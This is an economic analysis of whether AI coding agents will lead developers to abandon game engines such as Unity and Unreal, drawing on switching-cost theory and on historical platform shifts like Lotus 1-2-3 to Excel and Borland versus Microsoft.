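# Will AI coding assistants move developers to new platforms? Evidence from developer tools, game engines and middleware

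## What is the claim, and which markets does it concern?

Some investors expect AI coding assistants, which write or change program code at a developer's request, to make developers leave the platforms they use now. Users tend to stay with a platform once their work and skills depend on it, but these investors think developers will find that assistants do far more for them on some other product. The claim concerns older developer tools, meaning software that people use to make other software, such as the editor in which a programmer types, the online host that stores the code and the engine that runs a video game. Many of these products are platforms, which means that other people build on them and part of their value comes from what those people add, such as plug-ins, tutorials and ready-made art.

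The claim covers several markets, and moving takes more work in some than in others. A programmer can close one code editor and open the same files in another that afternoon, but a studio that changes its game engine has to rebuild much of the game. The two decisions are also fairly independent. In *The State of Game Development 2025*, a survey by JetBrains, which sells code editors, game developers most often named general-purpose editors such as Visual Studio Code and JetBrains' own Rider for writing code. A studio can therefore replace Rider with Cursor, an editor built around an AI assistant, and keep its game in the same engine. So the success of AI-centred editors is fairly weak evidence that developers will change engines.

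### What an engine does in a small game

A simple game might have the player roll a ball through a maze and pick up coins. In Unity, one of the leading engines, the maze is a scene, roughly a level (*Key concepts*, Unity manual). Everything in it (ball, walls, coins, camera, light) is a GameObject, and the developer gives each GameObject its behaviour by attaching components. One component holds the object's position and size, and another draws its surface. A Rigidbody subjects the ball to gravity, and a Collider gives the ball and the walls solid outlines, so that the ball stops when it hits something.

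The developer sets each coin's Collider to act as a trigger. When the ball overlaps a coin, Unity calls a function in a script, a short program written in C#. The function adds a point and removes the coin. The 3D models, textures and sounds are assets, source files that the developer mostly makes or buys elsewhere and imports. Finally, the developer builds the project. According to Unity's *Introduction to building*, this step turns the project into an application for one target platform, and each target needs its own support module.

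The developer in this example writes perhaps a page of code. Unity draws the game, handles gravity and collisions, and converts the game for each device. Much of the game exists only as settings inside the scene.

Middleware supplies one of these parts. Havok handles physics, while FMOD and Wwise handle sound. A studio could use Wwise to make the ball's rumble deepen as it speeds up, and leave everything else to the engine. A licensed engine is also middleware in a loose sense, but the term usually means a component rather than the whole engine.

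### How the suppliers earn money

Unity charges per seat, or for each person who uses the editor. Under the plans that Unity (2025) announced for 2026, customers with up to $200,000 in revenue and funding pay nothing, and larger ones pay $2,310 per seat a year. Unity's *Plans & Pricing* also lists an Enterprise tier, with negotiated prices, for businesses with more than $25 million in annual revenue. Unity earns more from advertising than from seats. In the third quarter of 2026, its advertising division brought in $457 million of its $622 million in revenue, and the division that includes the engine brought in the other $165 million, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Unity posts first profit since its IPO as Vector grows 126%* (2026).

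Epic Games, which makes Unreal Engine, charges a royalty instead. Epic Games' *Licensing* sets it at 5% of a game's lifetime gross revenue above $1 million and exempts sales through Epic's own store. The rate falls to 3.5% for eligible games that launch on that store no later than on others, according to Epic Games' *Unreal Engine's improved royalty reporting system*. Companies that use Unreal for other commercial work and earn more than $1 million a year pay $1,850 per seat.

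Godot is a free, open-source engine funded by donations. In November 2026, Godot Foundation's *Support the future of Godot* listed €35,629 a month in pledges and 1,839 members, plus €244,561 in one-time gifts for the year. Godot (2026) reported that monthly income has barely changed since the fund opened in September 2023, although use of the engine has grown. A surge in new users brings Godot very little money, at least at first.

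The price of sound middleware depends on the size of the project. FMOD's *Licensing* lists a flat fee per game, from nothing to $18,000, depending on the development budget. Audiokinetic, the maker of Wwise, charges per game and per device, or takes 1% of gross sales.

These pricing models can produce very different bills. Suppose ten people spend two years and $1 million on a game for PC and two consoles, and it grosses $3 million outside Epic's store. Unity seats for the two years cost $46,200. Unreal costs $100,000, or $70,000 at the lower rate, and Godot is free. Audio middleware adds $6,000 with FMOD or $16,000 with Wwise. If the game grosses $20 million instead, Unreal costs $950,000 at the full rate, while the Unity seats still cost $46,200.

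The business models also expose the vendors to AI in different ways. If agents let five people at a studio do the work of ten, Unity loses half its seat fees from that studio and Epic loses nothing. Unity earns money in other ways, and its Pro seat now includes a monthly allowance of credits for its AI tools. But its advertising business draws on games made with its engine, so Unity can lose more than the subscription when a studio leaves.

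### From completing lines to changing a project

The first widely used coding assistants completed lines of code. In the maze game, a developer would start typing the coin function, and the assistant would propose the rest. The developer then ran the game, noticed that the coin had not disappeared, and went back to fix the code. A coding agent does all of these steps itself. If asked to add a timer and a losing screen, it looks through the project, finds the script that counts coins, edits it, writes any new files it needs, runs the game or its tests, reads the errors and tries again. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) draws the same distinction between chat assistants, which offer suggestions, and agents, which inspect, edit, test and revise.

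The agent consists of an AI model and a scaffold, the program around the model that gives it files, tools and instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are scaffolds. For game development, the scaffold also needs access to the engine, because much of a game is stored in scenes rather than code. Unity provides this access through a command-line tool, an official plug-in for Claude Code, Codex and Grok, and a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models use external tools.

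Agents have improved quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the longest software task a leading model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. That length was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 17.4 hours for a model released in April 2026, though METR considers its method reliable only up to 16 hours. Malo and colleagues fitted a trend to these measurements and found that the length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023.

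### The argument, step by step

Konvoy's *The Great Unbundling of Game Engines* (2026) makes the fullest recent case for displacement in games. Konvoy is a venture investor in gaming, so it has a financial interest in the industry's direction. It estimates that Unity and Unreal together account for roughly 80% of games released on Steam, the largest PC game store. It expects separate AI tools to take over the engines' role in making art, animation and scripts, and open-source engines to take over the technical layer beneath.

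The investment firm Third Point has argued the opposite, that Unity and Unreal will not be easy to replace. Gamota's *AI game tooling after 7 months* (2026) reports that argument and judged that it still held in May 2026. It expected AI to be built into the existing engines and speed up parts of production. Both sides accept that AI changes how people make games, but they disagree about whether the existing engines will keep their customers.

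Reduced to steps, the general argument runs as follows.

| | Step | Question that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistants make developers much more productive. | Have AI coding assistants already changed which developer tools people use? |
| 2 | Assistants work better on some platforms than on others. | Do AI agents give some game engines an advantage that others cannot copy? |
| 3 | Established platforms cannot match this soon. | The same question, and: How have established software platforms lost their users in the past? |
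| 4 | The gain exceeds the cost of moving. | When does a switching cost protect an established product? What does it cost a studio to leave its engine or middleware? How far do coding agents lower the cost of moving? Does AI weaken the ecosystem that holds developers to a platform? |
| 5 | So users move. | What happened when engine owners gave customers a reason to leave? |

The premise that AI assistants make developers more productive is probably the safest of these, though the older studies conflict. Malo and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which an assistant sped developers up and a randomized trial in which early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers working in code they knew well. Today's agents are far stronger than the tools in either study. But productivity gains alone give little support to the claim that developers will switch platforms, because agents that help everyone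 equally on every platform give nobody a reason to leave.

The claim therefore depends on a difference between platforms. Konvoy expects one because it thinks AI tools can understand an open engine better by reading all of its code. It points to Cocos, whose owner made the engine fully open-source in January 2026 and gave AI as the reason. Konvoy overstates the contrast, because Epic also gives Unreal developers access to that engine's source code, although under its own licence. Unity is more closed than Unreal, since it gives only Enterprise customers access to its source code, and that access is read-only.

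There is now some evidence on whether incumbents can catch up. Unity opened its authoring platform to coding agents in early August 2026. *What Unity Software (U) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Williams, 2026) reports that Unity's chief executive, Matt Bromberg, told investors in November that daily users had risen 25% since that change. The figure is the company's own, and it doesn't separate newcomers from existing users who open the program more often. It is still evidence against the idea that established engines cannot adapt. Konvoy would reply that developers report their real gains from third-party tools, not from the AI features the engines supply.

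AI may change both sides of the comparison in step 4, raising the gain from moving and cutting the cost by doing some of the rebuilding. If the cost falls far enough, studios could leave an engine over price or mistrust even when no rival engine works better with AI. The conclusion could then still hold if steps 2 and 3 were both false.

### Three versions of the conclusion

"Users move" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may say little about the others.

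**New platforms with AI built in take share from old ones.** Soon after Unity's unpopular 2023 price change, the venture firm a16z argued that the leading game engines were more than 15 years old and designed for a different era of computing, and that generative AI created an opportunity for a new engine. Existing companies can pursue that opportunity too. Unity plans a full launch in 2027 of Spark, its own browser-based tool for people who have never programmed.

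**The assistant becomes the platform.** In this scenario, the developer opens Claude Code, describes what the game needs, and rarely looks at the engine, which the agent runs in the background. Unity could keep every seat and still lose something, since the agent might come to influence which engine a new project uses. Konvoy, though enthusiastic, doubts that most AI creation tools can hold customers. A studio can easily swap one asset generator for another, and Konvoy expects the lasting value to go to the makers of the underlying models, among others.

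**Developers need no engine, because AI writes what they need.** The maze game uses a small part of Unity, and an agent could write that part directly. More generally, Malo and colleagues argue that building a tool beats buying one when the cost of writing, checking, migrating, hosting and maintaining it, plus the expected cost of its failures, is less than the product's price and associated costs, including lock-in. In a 2026 McKinsey survey that they cite, 32% of respondents said their organization had passed up at least one software purchase because it could build the function with coding agents. Spending has not shifted toward in-house software so far. Purchased packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6% of US software investment between 2022 and 2025, while software that firms built for themselves fell from 14.0% to 13.3%. The in-house figure counts developers' pay, so it would miss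 extra output from the same staff. None of these figures is specific to game engines, which are much larger than the screen recorders and PDF tools for which the idea looks strongest.

In a more radical form of the claim, there is no program at all, and a model such as Google's Genie 3 generates the game world frame by frame as the player moves. Unity's shares fell 24% on the release of Google's Project Genie, according to superjoost in *Engine failure*. Gamota estimated that a 20-hour big-budget game made this way could cost tens of thousands of dollars per playthrough, against a retail price of about $70. Malo and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed score on one coding benchmark fell 39-fold in eight months, but the cost of a playthrough would have to fall more than a hundredfold to match the retail price, and the cost of generating video may not fall as fast as the cost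 of writing code.

Forecasts for games made from a prompt vary. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) reported a prediction that AI will eventually make full games as quickly as it makes websites, and that small teams directing agents could then match the largest productions. John Carmack, the programmer behind *Doom*, quoted in Willison (2025), also expected playable games from a prompt, but thought that dedicated teams would still make far better ones. Superjoost expects cheap, undifferentiated games to struggle to sell, because app stores and Steam already hold more games than players want.

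## When does a switching cost protect an established product?

A switching cost protects a product as long as it exceeds what the user expects to gain from a rival. Economists call that position lock-in. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the field, traces the cost to investments that suit only the current seller, such as equipment, training or a working relationship, which the user would have to make again for a new one. A game studio's main investments are the game itself, since most of its scenes and scripts work only in the engine they came from, and its staff's skill with that engine. The licence can be a small part of the total cost of switching. Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, cites a study in which installing a company-wide planning system cost eleven times as much as the software.

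### The rule for moving

Call the switching cost S and the yearly gain from the rival G. G covers everything that differs between the products, including price, speed of work and missing features. The user should move if

G/(1 + r) + G/(1 + r)² + … + G/(1 + r)ᵀ > S

where T is the number of years the gain lasts and r is the interest rate, which makes later gains count for less. Money already spent on the old engine doesn't appear in the rule. It matters only if the studio would have to spend it again.

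Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Switching Costs*, a technical note to their book *Information Rules*, use internet providers as an example. A customer pays p a month, a new provider offers a discount d on the first month, and switching causes the customer trouble worth s. The customer switches if (p − d) + p/r + s is less than p + p/r, where p/r is today's value of all the later payments. (The note prints the inequality sign backwards.) The later payments cancel, so the customer switches when d is greater than s.

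### What an incumbent can charge

If the incumbent and the rival are equally good and the rival sells at cost, the only gain from moving is avoiding the incumbent's premium, the amount it charges above cost. Ignoring interest, a user who looks T years ahead will accept a premium of up to S/T a year, where S is the cost of switching. If switching costs $180,000 and the user looks three years ahead, the limit is $60,000 a year.

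For a user who keeps buying indefinitely and pays at the start of each year, the limit on the markup is S × r/(1 + r). At 10% interest, that is about $16,400 a year on the same $180,000. Shapiro and Varian derive this limit, and Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, get the same one from a different model when the products are identical.

The yearly premium is small because the incumbent collects the switching cost only once, spread over the whole relationship. Biglaiser, Crémer and Dobos (2010), in *The Value of Switching Costs*, prove this for any number of periods. With two periods and no production costs, the proof is short:

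- In the last period, the incumbent charges S, the most its customers will pay before leaving.
- Rivals know that a customer they win today will pay them S tomorrow. They bid today's price down to −δS, where δ is the value today of a dollar next period.
- The incumbent can charge S more than that without losing anyone, so today it charges S − δS.
- Tomorrow's S is worth δS today, and the two add up to S.

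A firm's existing customers, or installed base, are therefore worth their number times each customer's switching cost. If 1,000 studios would each have to spend $180,000 to leave their engine vendor, they are worth $180 million to that vendor.

That result requires strong assumptions. The products must be equally good and cost the same to supply. Otherwise, as Varian's course slides, *Recognizing Lock-In*, explain, the incumbent's advantage must be added to the switching cost, or its disadvantage subtracted. The switching cost must also include the new supplier's cost of taking on the customer. In the slides' example, changing internet providers costs the customer $50 and the new provider $25, so the customer switches if the new provider can make $100 from them, but not if it can make only $70. Rivals must also be free to enter the market and have enough money to pay the whole switching cost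 up front.

Another assumption is that all customers face the same switching cost. Biglaiser and colleagues relax it by letting a share α of customers face the cost S while the rest switch for free. The incumbent's profit per customer becomes αS/(1 − δ + αδ). If half the customers face S and δ is 0.9, that is 0.91 S, although the average switching cost is only 0.5 S. A rival that cuts its price to win customers who face S also attracts those who switch for free, and they will leave again for the next cheap offer, so rivals offer smaller discounts. In a two-period version of the model, lowering every customer's switching cost can raise the incumbent's profit.

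The model assumes that rivals cannot tell hobbyists, who can leave an engine whenever they like, from studios. Engine vendors mostly can, because their prices depend on the customer's revenue, so it doesn't follow that hobbyists help to protect a vendor's income from studios.

If each customer also brings in advertising revenue a, Shapiro and Varian's price becomes c − a + S × r/(1 + r), where c is the cost of service. Competition passes the advertising revenue on to customers, so the price can fall below cost, but the value of a customer does not change. Unity earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it could keep the price of its editor low. A rival with no advertising business would need another source of money to match that price.

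### Do switching costs raise prices?

Klemperer (1987), in *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs*, showed that switching costs make otherwise identical products different to customers who have already bought one of them. Sellers may then charge as much as a cartel would, but the prospect of those profits makes them compete hard for customers early on. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest version, where s is the switching cost, the seller charges s below cost in the first period and s above cost in the second, so the customer pays the same in total as with no switching cost. Free engine tiers for small studios look a lot like the below-cost first period.

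In most of the richer models in their survey, switching costs raise prices on balance, but Dubé and colleagues found a different pattern. In their model, a seller can charge loyal customers more or cut its price to win customers who will be loyal later. A rival's cheap offers also force the incumbent to keep its own price down. In simulations with two equal sellers, average prices fell as switching costs increased from zero, and rose again only when those costs became large.

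*Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* estimated switching costs from supermarket purchases that households in a Midwestern city made between 1993 and 1995. For orange juice and margarine, the costs came to between 15% and 60% of the product's price. They lowered prices in the simulated market, by as much as 18% in the version of the paper published in 2009.

This probably describes code editors better than game engines. A programmer who changes editor loses perhaps a few days, whereas a $180,000 port costs nearly eight times the yearly bill for ten Unity Pro seats, well beyond the range that Dubé and colleagues estimated. Cabral (2012) found that switching costs strengthen competition where it is already strong and weaken it where it is weak. Rhodes (2013), in *Re-examining the Effects of Switching Costs*, found that they are more likely to raise prices in the short run than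 in the long run.

Established companies may cut their prices when a large switching cost falls. Viard's *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* found that AT&T and MCI did so once American businesses could keep their toll-free 800 numbers when they changed phone company. Prices fell most on the larger contracts, which fits the idea that big customers had been the hardest to move.

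AI could weaken an engine vendor's position without many studios leaving. In the simplest models nobody switches, because the incumbent always charges just little enough to keep its customers. If agents halve the switching cost S, the highest premium the incumbent can charge halves as well. The effect would then show up in prices and contract terms, not in the number of departures.

### A studio decides

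A hypothetical studio is partway through a game. A rival engine would be worth $60,000 a year to it for three years. Rebuilding the game on that engine, called porting, would take 3,000 hours at $60 an hour. A second studio is about to start a new game and would need only 300 hours of retraining. The hours are illustrative, and the example ignores interest.

| Situation | Three-year gain | Cost of porting | Studio in mid-game | Cost of retraining | Studio starting a game |
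|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | $180,000 | $180,000 | Indifferent | $18,000 | Moves |
| Agents halve the porting hours | $180,000 | $90,000 | Moves | $18,000 | Moves |
| The incumbent then adds AI, and the yearly gain falls to $20,000 | $60,000 | $90,000 | Stays | $18,000 | Moves |

Interest would make staying more attractive, since the cost of switching comes at once and the gains come later. At 10% a year, $60,000 a year for three years is worth about $149,000 today, so the mid-game studio in the first row would stay.

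In the last row, the incumbent is still the worse engine by $20,000 a year, but it keeps the customer. It only has to narrow the gap to less than $30,000 a year, because a gap that small doesn't justify the remaining cost of the port.

Whether switching pays also depends on how quickly the incumbent adds its own AI. Suppose the mid-game studio can port at the halved cost and expects the incumbent to catch up later. By moving, the studio gains $60,000 a year until the incumbent adds AI and $20,000 a year afterwards. The move pays only if the incumbent takes more than nine months, so an AI-centred newcomer with a six-month lead would not win studios of this kind.

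Klemperer (1987) argues in *Entry Deterrence in Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* that large switching costs keep newcomers out by denying them customers, but that small ones can too, because an incumbent with few captive customers will compete harder for the rest. If agents make porting easy, engine vendors therefore have more reason to respond quickly by cutting prices and adding features.

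The price of the engine alone would not justify a switch for the mid-game studio. If it has ten people on Unity Pro, a free engine of equal quality would save it $69,300 in seat fees over the three years, which is less than the $90,000 port. Agents would have to cut the port by more than 60%, to below 1,155 hours, before the saving covered it. For the studio starting a new game, the saving is almost four times the cost of retraining.

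### New projects move first

The studio with a new game moves in every row of the table because it has almost nothing to rebuild. To keep it, the incumbent would have to bring the yearly gap below $6,000. Farrell and Klemperer similarly conclude that, in markets generally, a small newcomer can often win unattached buyers easily but finds it very hard to win an incumbent's existing customers. An incumbent that must charge everyone the same price may be tempted to set it higher to earn more from existing customers, which leaves room for a newcomer to undercut it.

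Replacing an established engine would therefore be slow even if every studio eventually switched. If games take three years to make and studios start them at a steady rate, about a third of studios choose an engine each year. Even if all of them chose the newcomer, it would need three years to take the whole market, and longer if studios keep updating released games. The established engine's share of new projects would collapse well before its revenue did.

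Lock-in also rises and falls over the life of a game. Varian's slides, *Managing Lock-In* (1998), list training and data among the switching costs that grow with time. A studio is most exposed to its engine vendor shortly before release, and freest in the weeks before its next project begins. Varian advises buyers to bargain before they commit, keep a second supplier, choose open systems where they can, and keep control of their data. For a studio, that might mean writing the game's rules in ordinary code that rarely calls the engine, so that there is less to rebuild if it changes engines.

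But a new game is often not a completely clean start. A studio on its fifth game usually wants to reuse code, tools and art from the other four, and retraining its staff may take far more than 300 hours.

### Cheaper switching also helps customers leave the newcomer

Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs from transactional costs. A programmer who has learned two editors can switch between them without learning anything new, but someone who returns rented equipment and rents from another firm pays again at every change. The cost of porting a game is mostly transactional, since a game rebuilt on a new engine has to be rebuilt again to move to another.

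Agents that halve the cost of leaving Unity should also roughly halve the cost of leaving whatever replaces it. Suppose the mid-game studio moves, and its old vendor then improves so much that going back would be worth $35,000 a year for three years, or $105,000 in total. The studio would return if switching cost $90,000, but not at the old cost of $180,000.

By the installed-base result, a customer who needs $180,000 to leave is worth $180,000 to a vendor, and one who needs $90,000 is worth half as much. If switching costs fall, a new platform can win customers more easily, but each one brings in less, so it can't afford to discount as heavily to attract them. An investor who expects AI to remove the old vendors' lock-in, but values the new vendor as if it will have the same lock-in, is assuming that switching costs will fall and then recover. That could happen, for example if the new vendor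 stores projects in a format that agents handle badly, but the investor would need a separate argument for it.

### When built-in AI is a moat

A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps rivals from taking a firm's customers. Under the rule above, AI built into a platform can be a moat only by changing G, and only if it meets three conditions.

A feature has to be valuable enough to keep a studio from switching. One worth $5,000 a year to the mid-game studio would cut the rival's advantage from $60,000 to $55,000, and the studio would still leave.

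The AI must also be hard to copy. In the last row of the table, the incumbent's AI is worth $40,000 a year, and the newcomer can presumably build something similar. Once it does, the gap returns to $60,000. A studio that expects this will stay only if it thinks the copy will take more than two years and three months. Few software features have stayed unmatched that long since coding agents became good, although a feature that depends on private data might.

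Finally, the same help must not be available through open interfaces. If a studio can connect Claude Code or Codex to either engine, through the Model Context Protocol or a command line, and gets the same $40,000 of help on both, the help cancels out and G is $60,000 again. Farrell and Klemperer argue more generally that compatibility often neutralises the advantage of a large installed base. If developers get their real gains from third-party tools, as Konvoy believes, Unity's built-in AI gives it little protection, and an AI assistant inside a new engine gives that engine little advantage, because the same tools would work on both.

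An incumbent that fails all three conditions can still benefit from adding AI. Matching a rival's features removes the reason to leave, and existing customers then stay to avoid the cost of porting. This does little to protect the incumbent when developers choose a platform for a new project.

### When nobody wants to move alone

A studio's choice of engine also depends on what other studios choose, because of network effects, the gains to each user when more people use the same product. For engines, these effects come mostly from complements, products that make the engine more valuable, such as plug-ins and asset packs. More studios on an engine attract more plug-in makers, whose products attract more studios.

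Suppose two studios share plug-ins and freelance staff, and this sharing is worth $50,000 a year to each while both use the same engine. Apart from the sharing, a new engine is worth $20,000 a year more to each studio than the old one. Both would gain if they moved together, but a studio that moves alone gains $20,000 and loses $50,000, so neither moves, even if porting is free. Farrell and Klemperer call network effects strong when everyone prefers to do what the others do. Both staying on the old engine and both moving to the new one are then stable outcomes, and past choices often decide which happens.

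The advantage of using what everyone else uses qualifies the claim that new projects move first. Farrell and Klemperer illustrate this with the QWERTY keyboard. New typists have nothing to unlearn, yet almost all of them learn QWERTY. If its layout is 5% slower and typing fills a fifth of the working day, the advantage of using the same keyboard as everyone else must be worth at least 1% of a typist's earnings. Liebowitz and Margolis, economists who have long disputed the story, doubt that QWERTY is much worse, in which case the example would be weaker evidence. Software provides better evidence. Brynjolfsson and Kemerer, whom Farrell and Klemperer cite, estimated that the installed base accounted for up to 30% of the price of the leading spreadsheet in the late 1980s.

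Farrell and Klemperer compare two ways users can move to a better product. In a gradual switch, new users adopt the better product and existing users stay with the old one, so nobody bears a switching cost but everyone loses some of the benefit of a shared network. In a coordinated switch, everyone moves at once, which preserves the network but requires existing users to bear the switching cost, and many will refuse. A newcomer can try to start a gradual switch by paying early adopters whose choices influence others. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains why this is hard for a product that arrives late.

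Coding agents deal with only part of this problem. *Switching Costs* (2025), a teaching chapter, notes that even if people could move all their data to a new social network, as they can a phone number, their friends would still be on the old one. Likewise, when an agent ports a studio's game to a new engine, the plug-in makers, the tutorials and the pool of people who know the old engine don't move with it. The port costs less, but the $50,000 in the example stays the same unless AI also replaces some of what the ecosystem supplies.

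Users can also avoid having to choose. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) lists converters and multi-homing, which means using two products at once, as one of its four paths. Households that bought DVD players kept their video recorders, so the new format didn't have to replace the old one immediately. A studio could similarly try a new engine on a small game while keeping its main game on the old one. Agents that can work in both engines make that easier, and an agent that translates a plug-in from one engine to another is in effect a converter. Agents may weaken network effects most by helping studios in these two ways.

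Opportunities to displace an established product may still be rare. Bresnahan and Greenstein, also cited in Farrell and Klemperer's survey, argue that real competition for a whole market occurs only occasionally, so a better product is often necessary for success but not sufficient.

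## How have established software platforms lost their users in the past?

Businesses mostly buy computers from the vendor they already use. Economists can measure how strong this tendency is because governments and market researchers recorded what each office owned before it bought again.

### What incumbency is worth

*Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?* (Greenstein, 1990) uses US government inventories to trace federal offices' purchases of mainframes, the large central computers of the time, between 1972 and 1983. Among offices that had owned machines from only one maker, 84% of Honeywell's customers bought from the same maker again, compared with 73% of Univac's and 56% of IBM's. In private industry, IBM kept about 90% of its customers.

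IBM may have lost federal computer orders because programs for its old 1400 series carried over badly to the replacements, the System/360 and later the 370. Greenstein tested this explanation with a statistical model of about 600 purchases, which predicted each office's choice from its history and needs. For makers other than IBM, already having a machine in the office multiplied the odds of winning the next order by roughly 13 to 17. IBM had a similar advantage in offices with a 360 or 370, but no measurable advantage in offices with only older IBM machines. Many people had blamed politics instead, because they believed that the congressman who oversaw federal computer buying held up orders from IBM.

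An office with a 1400 had to convert its programs whether it stayed with IBM or left. The switching cost appeared on both sides of the comparison and cancelled out. A game engine's owner would make the same mistake by releasing a version so different that every studio had to rebuild its project anyway. (Owners can also drive customers away through a sale or a price change, as those of RenderWare and Unity did.)

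Repeat buying doesn't prove lock-in, since satisfied customers also come back. The IBM comparison helps distinguish lock-in from satisfaction, because an office that simply liked IBM would have stayed with it whichever IBM machine it had. But the offices that still had a 1400 in the 1970s may have been unusual in other ways.

Offices buying networking equipment in the late 1990s were more likely to choose a maker they already used, even though open protocols in principle let them mix makers. Routers direct traffic between office networks, and switches do a simpler, faster version of the job within one. *Network Effects and Switching Costs in the Market for Routers and Switches* (Forman and Chen, 2003) used a market-research survey covering 1996 to 1998, with about 1,000 router purchases, and estimated that owning a maker's routers multiplied the odds of choosing it again by 3.6. That raised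 the probability from 72% to 90% for Cisco, the market leader, and from 11% to 31% for the much smaller 3Com. Owning Cisco switches also made an office more likely to choose Cisco routers.

The standards covered how network equipment exchanged data, but not the software that staff used to configure it, which differed from maker to maker. *Can Vendors Influence Switching Costs and Compatibility in an Environment with Open Standards?* (Chen and Forman, 2006), the published version of the study, adds that vendors kept switching costs high through product suites and broad product lines, among other methods. Similarly, the Model Context Protocol lets an agent connect to any game engine that supports it, but leaves each engine's scenes and scripts in their own format.

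Switches were new in the mid-1990s, and the data also show that they weakened lock-in to router suppliers. An office with 3Com routers had a 42% chance of buying 3Com routers again in an ordinary purchase, but only a 26% chance when it bought switches at the same time, usually because it was redesigning its network. The opening for rivals didn't last because buyers preferred one supplier for both products. A maker that sold both was about 60% more likely to win an order for both than an otherwise identical maker that sold only one. If coding agents push studios to reorganise how they work, some may reconsider their engine too, but a vendor that offers both an engine and good AI tools would have an advantage.

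These estimates are probably too high. In server operating systems, the measured lock-in shrinks considerably once the model allows for lasting differences in buyers' preferences.

### From Lotus 1-2-3 to Excel

The spreadsheet market changed leaders twice in about ten years, from VisiCalc to Lotus 1-2-3 and then to Excel. Liebowitz and Margolis trace these changes through magazine reviews, prices and sales in *Major Markets*, a chapter of their book *Winners, Losers & Microsoft*. VisiCalc, the original spreadsheet, sold for $250. Lotus 1-2-3 came out in January 1983 at $495 with many more functions, and by October it was outselling VisiCalc. It then led for almost a decade. In 1987, the year Microsoft brought Excel from the Macintosh to the PC, Tech Insider's *Microcomputer Software Field Is Narrowing to Three* still carried a description of 1-2-3 as the market's "Rock of Gibraltar".

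Moving from Lotus 1-2-3 to Excel was expensive. Many of the macros companies had written, small programs that automate work inside a spreadsheet, would stop working. Excel also needed Windows, more memory and preferably a mouse, which few PCs then had. In a 1988 comparison of six spreadsheets, it came last by a wide margin in five of seven speed tests. But reviewers thought it was the most capable spreadsheet available. By 1992 it had passed 1-2-3 in *PC World*'s reader rankings, and 1-2-3 won only once in about ten years of comparative reviews.

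Lotus responded slowly and split its work among several versions. It maintained two for DOS, the text-based system that preceded Windows, and made a graphical one for OS/2, an operating system that failed. A 1993 review, zisman.ca's *Lotus 1-2-3 R. 4*, described the Windows version as several years late. Lotus also sued competitors whose spreadsheets could run 1-2-3 macros, and Borland had to remove that function from its spreadsheet, Quattro. Borland won the case on appeal in 1995, when Excel was already well ahead.

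Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that it took five years because users expected Lotus to catch up. Software products often overtake each other, so it makes little sense to go to the trouble and expense of switching every time a rival pulls ahead. Users left only after two generations of 1-2-3 had disappointed them. The mid-game studio in the earlier example reasons the same way when it asks whether its engine vendor will add AI within nine months.

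Excel's gains and 1-2-3's losses in market share were also fairly steady. If network effects had been very strong, Excel's share should have grown slowly at first and then shot up as users followed each other. Buyers had paid a premium for the leading spreadsheet's installed base, but they still switched.

The book has a possible conflict of interest, since its publisher, the Independent Institute, received some funding from Microsoft. MIT Technology Review's *Benevolent Microsoft* (2000) compared its optimism to that of Dr. Pangloss. The main rival explanation for Excel's success is that Microsoft owned Windows and bundled Excel with Word. The book counters that Excel had already won on the Macintosh, where Microsoft did not own the operating system. That is good evidence of Excel's quality, but it doesn't show how Excel would have done on the PC if Lotus had shipped a strong Windows version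 in 1990. Excel's lead in quality and the move to Windows came at almost the same time, so reviews alone can't separate their effects.

WordPerfect was the leading word processor on DOS, but it released its Windows version more than a year after Windows 3.0 and similarly lost the market to Microsoft Word. A 1997 dissertation by Andrea Breuhan, cited by Forman and Chen, found that the move from DOS to Windows lowered the cost of switching from WordPerfect to Word. Firms changing operating systems had to replace their software and retrain their staff anyway.

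### New machines and new users

In *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999) describe a pattern they call indirect entry, based on thirty years of the computer business. Newcomers could not beat IBM by selling better mainframes to its customers. Minicomputers and workstations found buyers whose needs IBM's mainframes did not serve. Like studios starting a new game, those buyers had nothing to convert. The new platforms built up their own software and users, improved, and eventually competed for the work that mainframes did.

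Leadership in PC software also changed with the machines. Bresnahan (2004), in *Creative Destruction in the PC Industry*, counts three eras of spreadsheets and word processors, each with a different dominant firm. In spreadsheets, VisiCalc led on the early machines, Lotus on the IBM PC and Microsoft under Windows.

Market leaders often fail to dominate the next era, even though they have obvious reasons to prepare for it. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, attribute this failure at IBM and Microsoft to the difficulty of running an old business and a new one in the same firm. Lotus, which divided its effort between DOS and Windows, looks like a smaller example.

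### Borland's tools against Microsoft's

Borland's Turbo Pascal (1983) combined an editor and a fast compiler (the tool that turns code into a program that runs) for $49.95, when many compilers cost several hundred dollars. Microsoft tried to compete by copying the idea with QuickPascal in 1989, but this did not work and it soon dropped the product.

Windows changed the competition between Microsoft and Borland. In 1991 Microsoft released Visual Basic, which let programmers draw a window with its buttons and then write the code for each button. Other companies sold ready-made parts for it, which gave developers another reason to choose it. Borland responded in 1995 with Delphi, which used the same drawing method but produced programs that usually ran much faster. Microsoft added a comparable compiler to Visual Basic in 1997. It had also hired Delphi's chief designer, Anders Hejlsberg, in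 1996, and he later designed C#, the language used for Unity's scripts.

A company that moved from Borland's Delphi to Visual Basic had to rewrite its programs in another language, so many companies left their old programs in Delphi and started new ones with Microsoft's tools. Borland's decline therefore took more than a decade. Borland sold its developer tools in 2008 for about $23 million, and their new owner still sells Delphi.

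Borland's Delphi was probably better than Microsoft's competing product for at least two years. But Microsoft decided how Windows would change and could prepare its own tools in advance, while Borland had to adapt afterward. A maker of AI tools for Unity or Unreal is in Borland's position, since the engine vendor controls the interfaces the tool depends on.

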